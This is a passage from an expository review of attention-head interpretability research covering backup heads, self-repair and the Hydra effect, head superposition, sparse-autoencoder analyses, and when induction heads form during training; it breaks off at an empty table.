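Neither test shows whether B contributes in the intact model. If, with the original numbers, B added nothing while A was present and 2 logits once A was gone, removing A would still leave a margin of 1, and so would keeping only B. To tell this kind of backup from a working copy, an experimenter has to measure B's *direct effect* in the intact model, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit, apart from any influence on later components. In Singh and colleagues' model, the heads had induction patterns without any ablation, which suggests that they were working copies.

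### Backups in the indirect-object circuit

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification because the missing name is the sentence's indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. Along one chosen route at a time, such as directly to the logits or to a later head's queries, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They found 26 heads in seven classes, which work roughly as follows on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

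1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the last token. There it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John".
3. The three name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
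4. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits.
5. Eight backup name movers contribute little until an experimenter ablates the regular ones.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. In their test sentences, the correct name led by 2.57 logits on average, and ablating all three name movers changed this lead by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

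One method for finding backup heads ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much more damage the ablation does when the name movers are gone. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

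Two further experiments make this fairly convincing. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups (the score was 40%), so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. They also removed the name movers while holding the selected heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in those heads had kept it from falling as far.

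McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that the negative name movers also compensate, but by suppressing the answer less. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" makes this head attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

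The backup heads respond in the opposite direction, and their weights suggest that they attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers would therefore make the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal the backup heads respond to, but most of it lay outside the residual stream direction that directly raises the name's logit.

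Whether a head counts as a "backup" also depends on the task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in more general text without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the regular name movers read, the heads began copying names in the Mary-and-John sentences too. The backups seem to be ordinary name movers that copy little in those sentences because heads in earlier layers have already written to the residual stream.

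### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behavior in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. In most cases, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

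In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that later MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, which they call erasure, and that these layers lower it less when the attention layer promoting that answer is ablated.

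At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed considerably more to the recovery after ablations of earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the recovery came from reduced erasure. The 92% figure sometimes quoted for layer 23 is the share of variance across prompts that the compensation explains, not the share of the damage that the model repaired.

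Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla experiments ruled this out, because the model was trained without dropout and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

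### How much the model repairs

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads on ordinary training text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and the total falls by only 0.2 when it is gone, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

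Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect on a token hardly predicted the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda also remark, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If that is right, the redundancy of induction heads comes from duplicates, not backups.

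Part of the repair needs no other head or MLP to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so ablating the head shortens the vector, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller, and everything that remains grows. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it,

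$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 12 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head subtracts 0.51 from the logit and the rescaling adds 0.24. The logit falls by only 0.27, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat this as a rough estimate because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, in language models judging statements true or false. The difference may come partly from what the two studies measured, since Ahmad and colleagues used the margin between two answers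 rather than a single score. A 2% increase adds 0.24 to a 12-logit score but only 0.06 to a 3-logit margin.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that erase less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons help most depends on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

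A newer study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), splits repair into reduced copy suppression, rescaling and a "backup response". When ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more heads ablated, it was at least twice as large as the contribution from reduced copy suppression. But the backup response is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs, so a large value does not show that the model has many dedicated backups.

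The published shares are not comparable, because each is a fraction of something different.

| Study | What compensates | Amount | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Negative heads suppress less | 39% of compensation by later components | Name movers ablated in GPT-2 small |
| McGrath and colleagues | Later attention layers and reduced erasure | About 70% of the lost logit | Middle attention layers ablated in Chinchilla 7B |
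| Rushing and Nanda | Rescaling | About 30% of a head's direct effect | Single heads ablated in several models |
| *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* | All other heads and MLPs | 53% of total repair | Ten retrieval heads ablated in GPT-2 XL |

Ablation can still be useful because repair is incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so those should still stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, because the amount of repair differs between them and can change which ones a researcher includes in a circuit.

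### Is compensation a by-product of the ablation?

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and training does not prepare the model for such a state. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. They became more cautious after finding that simple rescaling causes some of the apparent repair, and they warn that other cases may also be side effects.

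Ahmad and colleagues make the most developed version of this argument, using the dose scale on which +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They propose that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the earlier component, $\gamma_r$ is a fixed strength of connection, and $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes independently of it. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, they call $r$ a "counterweight", because it pushes against the earlier component even before the ablation.

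An ordinary ablation compares only the intact model with full removal of a signal, so it can't distinguish a component that responds linearly from a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone. Removing part of the signal can separate these explanations. Suppose a component contributes 0 logits in the intact model and 2 after full removal. With half the signal left, it should contribute 1 logit if its response is linear, but still about 0 if it is that kind of backup.

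Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 in four language models and tested the lines at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by 9% of a component's range. Of 81 later components, most of them much smaller than a head, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

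This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence against backups in general, because a negative slope fits two kinds of component. With $\text{own}_r=0$ and $\gamma_r=-2$, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and 0 after removal, so it was already opposing the answer before the removal. With $\text{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-2$, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 after removal, as a dormant backup that responds gradually would. To tell these apart, we need the component's contribution in the intact model as well as the slope. McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that the Mary-and-John circuit contains both kinds, with the negative heads as counterweights and the backup name movers closer to the dormant case.

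There is also evidence that models contain opposing components for reasons unrelated to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. In OLMo 7B, this reversal was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down changed the reversal almost in proportion. A model built this way would appear to repair itself under ablation even if it had never learned to handle missing parts. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

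Other results suggest that not all compensation is an artifact of unnatural ablations. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found repair after rounding the weights of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads to 4 bits, which weakens the heads without removing them, although the researchers deliberately used a poor rounding procedure. A better test would leave the model undamaged and check whether the backups contribute more on ordinary sentences where the name movers happen to contribute little. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backups sometimes copy names in general text, which is some evidence that they do, but did not report whether this happens specifically when the regular name movers are weak.

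## The view that single heads are the wrong unit of analysis

Asking whether a head is specialized or redundant assumes that it has one job. But a head may do several unrelated jobs, in which case researchers call it polysemantic, or the model may spread one job over several heads, so that none of them can be understood on its own. There is good evidence for polysemantic heads in real language models. The evidence for jobs spread over several heads is less direct, and some of it may only reflect duplicate heads.

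### How two heads can share one rule

Superposition is when a network represents more features or functions than it has units by spreading each one over several units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes, suggested that this can happen with attention heads.

Suppose a model has to learn two rules: after "0 ... 1" the next token is 4, and after "0 ... 2" it is 5. A head that attends from the current token back to the 0 copies information only from the 0. It therefore raises the same tokens whether the current token is 1 or 2, so it can't implement both rules by itself. When Anthropic trained one-layer models on more rules of this kind than the models had heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

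Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how two heads can handle many such rules. Head 0 attends to the current token and predicts 4 after every 1 and 5 after every 2. If there is a 0, head 1 attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0's prediction. Both heads' jobs are easy to describe, and after working this out, Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

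*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, by Greenspan and Wynroe, gives a clearer case in a trained two-head model. Each text contains two tokens from the range 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, among filler tokens. Each of the ten possible pairs has an arbitrary answer, which the model has to give. Each head attends to only one of the two tokens, the one that ranks higher in that head's fixed order. The order is 2, 3, 4, 1 for head A and 1, 4, 3, 2 for head B.

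In a text that contains 3 and 4, head A attends to the 3. If the text had contained a 2, head A would have attended to that instead, so its output can leave out the answer for the pair 2–3. It raises the answers for 1–3, 3–3 and 3–4. Head B attends to the 4 and, for the same reason, leaves out the answer for 1–4. The logits in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Greenspan and Wynroe found.

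| Answer assigned to the pair | Head A adds | Head B adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1–3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3–3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2–4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4–4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the heads give the correct answer a probability of about 97%. Head A alone gives about a third to the correct answer and to each of two wrong ones. Because the answers are arbitrary, someone who studied only head A would just see it raise the probabilities of three unrelated tokens.

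Greenspan and Wynroe report that a single head can solve the task if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions. The heads in their example had five, so one head would have been enough. In another toy experiment, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes training two heads to imitate five. The five functions ended up in superposition when the value and output weights were sparse (mostly zero), but usually not when they were dense. Training can therefore produce superposition under some conditions, and the question is whether large language models meet them.

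### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence from real models comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few active features. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. They put the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, before the output matrix, to form a vector $z$ of 768 numbers, and trained the autoencoder to approximate it:

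$$z=\sum_i f_i d_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length one, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is on the current token. Most of the $f_i$ are zero. The constant $b$ is the same for all tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

Each direction consists of 12 slices, one per head, so the length of a slice indicates how much that head writes to the feature. If one head's slice has length 0.8, another's has length 0.6 and the rest have length zero, the two heads' shares of the total length are 57% and 43%.

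The approximation is reasonably good. In most layers, 15 to 21 features were active per token. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's recovered 76% to 99% of the loss difference between the intact model and one with that layer's output set to zero. These percentages probably overstate the quality of the approximation a little, because setting the output to zero can exaggerate the damage from losing it. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled, though they looked at only 30 per layer.

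They then inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

That figure is rough because it depends on how broadly the inspector defines a job. A head that copied names, digits and dates could be counted as having three jobs or just one, copying. Ten features are also a small sample, so the 14 candidates may have other jobs that the survey missed.

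Kissane and colleagues checked one head without relying on the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They wrote a test set for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both test sets. It's hard to see the two tasks as one, so at least this head is polysemantic.

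The features also showed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small that look like duplicates. When only one token before the target repeats, head 5.5 has an induction score of 0.7, while head 5.1 scores below 0.3. Head 5.1 rises above 0.7 when two or more tokens repeat. Kissane and colleagues also took real passages with longer repeats and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 stayed at 0.43. This supports using finer units, but the finding is still about heads, since it shows that these two are less redundant than they looked.

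Studying features explained part of the Mary-and-John circuit that studying heads had not. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on some signal about the repeated name's position, but they didn't work out what it was. Kissane and colleagues found three features that depend on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. This preserved 93% of the logit difference when the altered sentences had new names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", and 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

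### A polysemantic head need not be in superposition

A neuron in an MLP layer writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 small). *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a head can therefore put each of its jobs in a different direction, and later layers can read them separately without using any other head. The survey of GPT-2 small is evidence that heads have several jobs, but it doesn't show that a single job is spread over several heads.

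HeadVis is a tool for examining what a head does across ordinary text. The researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found an early head with three jobs:

- It attends from a newline to the previous newline, which helps the model compute the width of a line.
- It connects the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

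Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head's three jobs are distinct, because its queries, keys and outputs for them formed separate clusters. Their description was still incomplete. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that nothing in their earlier examples had suggested.

Earlier work had identified a second head as the one that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. But none of the ordinary passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, in sentiment labels and dialogues as well as in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single, broader function, but they can't yet state that function precisely enough to test it.

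They only partly understand a third head. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clean on ordinary text, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. A researcher who had only the 185 sentences would have given this head a misleadingly neat label.

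### Replacing heads with thousands of smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, it should be possible to find better ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains replacements for the attention layers of two models. Each replacement layer has thousands of small heads, called units here to distinguish them from the model's own heads, and each unit writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, and only the 64 most active units write to any given token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in a layer, with 128 active per token.

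Some of these units have very narrow functions. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way.

He and colleagues also counted how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output. For about half of the units, one head is enough. About a quarter need two heads, an eighth need three, and the rest need more. (The main text of the paper says that about 25% of units span several heads, but the detailed breakdown in its appendix gives half.)

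Duplicate heads could also produce this result, which otherwise looks like good evidence that models spread jobs across heads. One of the units performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which are induction heads. Two working copies of one head, each writing "you" in the same direction, would also produce this near-even split. Under Greenspan and Wynroe's description of superposition, the separate heads should be hard to interpret, but these two aren't.

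Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer of an 18-layer model. It kept the layer's original attention patterns, and each feature moved information using its own weighted mixture of them. A version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also messier, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

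They called this a moderate update towards superposition, which seems about right. Some loss was inevitable because the restricted version is a special case of the free one. Duplicate heads may explain part of the rest, because if two heads do the same job with slightly different patterns, the restricted version needs a separate feature for each. But duplicate heads don't obviously explain why the features became harder to interpret.

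Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that jobs span more than one layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on the heads' value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose those layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so similar heads in different layers could again explain some of the reduction.

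In 2026, Luger and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, wrote that they suspect some functions are spread across heads, but that they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Tracing attention through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, kept the model's heads and used features to explain why each head attends where it does. If a sparse autoencoder splits the residual stream into features, each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

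$$x_qW_QW_K^\top x_k^\top=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\left(u_iW_QW_K^\top u_j^\top\right)+\text{other terms}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams of the attending and attended tokens, $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' activities at the two tokens. The other terms come from biases and from the autoencoder's errors. If a "yellow" feature has activity 2, a "banana" feature has activity 3, and the head's weights give the pair a coefficient of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

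The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they didn't. The researchers had instead expected the model to work out the banana's color first and compare it with the one in the question. In the "yellow" prompt, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

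Feature-level tracing can show that a head has a more general job than one prompt suggests. It still describes the computation in terms of heads, because it records how much each head contributes to each connection between features. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads apply only to the prompt they were studying.

They also ran into a problem that complicates ablation, which is that other heads can compensate for the ones being changed. Haiku completes "Aunt Sally ... Aunt" with "Sally". To stop it, they removed a feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys, but they had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect the difference is due to this compensation, known as the Hydra effect.

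*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) suggests that training can concentrate a model's computation in fewer heads. After further training made GPT-2's attention patterns sparse, less than a third as many heads accounted for 90% of an average connection between features. In one example, five heads did what had taken more than forty. But the further training produced a different model, so the result doesn't show that the original used more heads than it needed.

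### Reasons to keep studying heads

Heads have the practical advantage of being parts of the model itself. Researchers can ablate a head, or compare it with a head in another model, without training a second network and then having to determine whether a result reflects the original model or the second network.

The replacements are also incomplete. He and colleagues' units leave about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained, and most never become active. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model recognized the correct answer, because the autoencoder's errors hid the relevant inputs. A second training run might also find different units, so a claim about one unit is much stronger if it still holds after the replacement is retrained.

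The design of the replacement also affects which units it finds. He et al. found separate units that perform induction for last names, for abbreviations and for the token "ve". Luger et al. object that units with only one output direction will split a general behavior like induction into many pieces, when it might be better understood as one.

The replacement still contains something much like a head. He and colleagues group units that share query and key weights, and they describe each group as almost identical to an original head, apart from the limit on how many units can be active. The approximation became much worse when they used fewer sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads, or made the queries and keys shorter than the originals. This suggests that the model's own heads are a sensible unit for studying where attention goes, even if they are too coarse for studying what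 information it moves.

A good test would be to split the three-job head in Haiku into three smaller heads that together reproduce its output, as Luger and colleagues propose. If the split worked and removing one piece affected only the job involving years, heads would be bundles of jobs that researchers could separate one head at a time. "Specialized" and "redundant" would then apply to each job. If researchers could recover the pieces only by including neighboring heads, that would favor superposition. The strongest evidence for superposition would be a behavior in a real language model that researchers can't explain from any single head but can explain by looking at a few heads together. The case for single heads as the unit of analysis would be stronger if descriptions of them predicted their behavior on ordinary text as well as descriptions of the replacement units do.

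## When specialized heads appear during training

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully trained models. Researchers can see when heads take on their roles by following a model through training. They can also change the training and check whether a role still develops, which is a different question from whether the finished model depends on that role.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

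In-context learning means using the earlier part of a text to predict the rest of it better. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. They saved snapshots of 34 models during training, with one training run per model. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. (A loss 0.4 nats lower means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.)

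Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, never developed much in-context learning. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, the only stretch of training in which it became steeper.

The predictions that changed most involved repeated text. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". You would expect both changes from induction.

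Still, the shared timing is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that this may be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which could produce induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could seem to coincide when they didn't.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, each head mixes the previous token's key into the current one, so an induction head no longer depends on a previous-token head:

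$$k_j^{\text{new}}=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why the modified-key experiment adds to the evidence from ablation. Ablating an induction head in a trained model shows that the model depends on the head at that point, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. Modifying the keys tests whether it did. The test is imperfect because the new keys let a head search for any pair of adjacent tokens, so they may have helped with more than induction.

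Olsson and colleagues made six arguments in all, and the causal ones apply mainly to small models.

| Evidence | Kind | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Changing the keys shifts in-context learning | Interventional | Mainly small models |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
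| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Large models |
| The weights explain how induction works | Mechanistic | Mainly small models |
| Large models resemble small ones on these measurements | Analogy | Large models |

In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. For large models, the claim that induction heads supply most of it rests on correlation and analogy. That claim is also better supported at the moment of the transition than at the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over while the total amount of in-context learning stays at 0.4 nats.

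### Predicting when induction heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not universal. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per update) and context lengths (the number of tokens per sequence). To date the appearance of induction heads, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models. The number of training tokens at the bend was approximately

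$$N=T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000,$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length.

The Pythia models used $B=1024$ and $C=2048$, so $B^{0.63}$ is about 79 and $C^{0.38}$ is about 18. This gives $N\approx 574{,}000\times 79\times 18$, or about 0.8 billion tokens. Each update covers $1024\times 2048$ tokens, about 2.1 million, so induction heads should start to form after roughly 390 updates. That is less than 0.3% of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens.

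Both exponents are below one, so using more tokens per update reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form, but less than proportionally. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by 23% and raises the tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. Larger batches therefore make induction heads appear earlier when training is measured in updates, but later when it is measured in tokens.

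The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this is inflated because both counts include the number of tokens per update as a factor, and that number ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A harder test is to fit the law to 80% of the models and predict the number of *updates* for the rest. In five such tests, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. Adding model size as a predictor made no significant difference.

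Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of the settings with three seeds. The standard deviation of the emergence point across seeds ranged from about 2% to 16%, which is small compared with the effect of batch size and context length. The exponents are less certain. Refitting the law to these runs gave a stronger effect of batch size, and the average of the refitted laws predicts that Pythia's induction heads emerge at about 330 updates instead of 390.

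Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction and previous-token heads appeared within roughly the first 0.3–2% of training in all three. Xu reports that OLMo's induction heads appeared at 23 billion tokens. OLMo's updates contain about 2 million tokens, like those in the worked example, so the law would predict that the heads appear before 1 billion.

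Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, whereas Xu counts a head only once its attention to the right token is at least 50 times a baseline. The checkpoints are also coarse. For OLMo, the last checkpoint Xu used before the one at 23 billion tokens was at 10 billion, and OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained induction heads. In these two models, heads that attend mainly to the first token became common only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

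### What the training data must contain

A model gains from induction only if its training text repeats itself in a predictable way. Aoyama and colleagues found that models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. More than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens. With longer contexts, raising the share of passages that contained a repeated pair made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but did not significantly change when the rise began.

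They then separated two properties of the data. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the passage "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four repeats are followed by the same token as before, A by B and E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the passage, so the reliability is 0.5.

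Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text that imitated the word-pair statistics of real text, each with a different combination of the two properties. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was close to

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.37 to form at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the amount of repetition. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both kinds of text contain the same number of repeated pairs.

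Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. In a further set of artificial languages, induction heads did not form, as measured by the prefix-matching score, when each token was statistically independent of the one before it, even with both properties set to 0.9. Other measures showed some induction-like behavior in these models.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ranked Pythia's training passages by their effect on a particular head. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example changes a chosen measurement. They then retrained four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and either ignored or duplicated the top-ranked passages, which made up at most 10% of the data.

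Ignoring these passages delayed or held back the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with randomly chosen passages made little difference. The method also worked for previous-token heads. For induction heads, many of the top passages were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of the same few characters. The scores eventually reached similar levels with or without the top passages, so these passages affected when the heads formed but weren't essential.

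In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments, and the researchers regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support it. The result is some evidence, but the repetitive passages train the whole model, not just the induction heads, so they could also improve in-context learning in other ways.

### Why the change is sudden

An induction circuit needs several parts, and each does little for induction without the others. Singh and colleagues tested whether this explains the sudden change, using their two-layer model trained on handwritten characters. The full model learned several induction heads whose effects add together, so they simplified it by leaving only one second-layer head active.

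In a method called clamping, the researchers fix some of the model's internal values from the start of training at what a finished circuit would produce, and let the rest of the model learn. If the rest then improves smoothly, the sudden change in normal training must come from its interaction with the fixed parts.

A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why interaction produces a jump. Suppose a model learns three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

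$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc).$$

This rate rises from about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1 to 0.22 when all three reach 0.5, so the loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate becomes $1-a$, which starts at 0.9 and declines steadily, so there is no plateau.

Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the real circuit and compared the loss curves.

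| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
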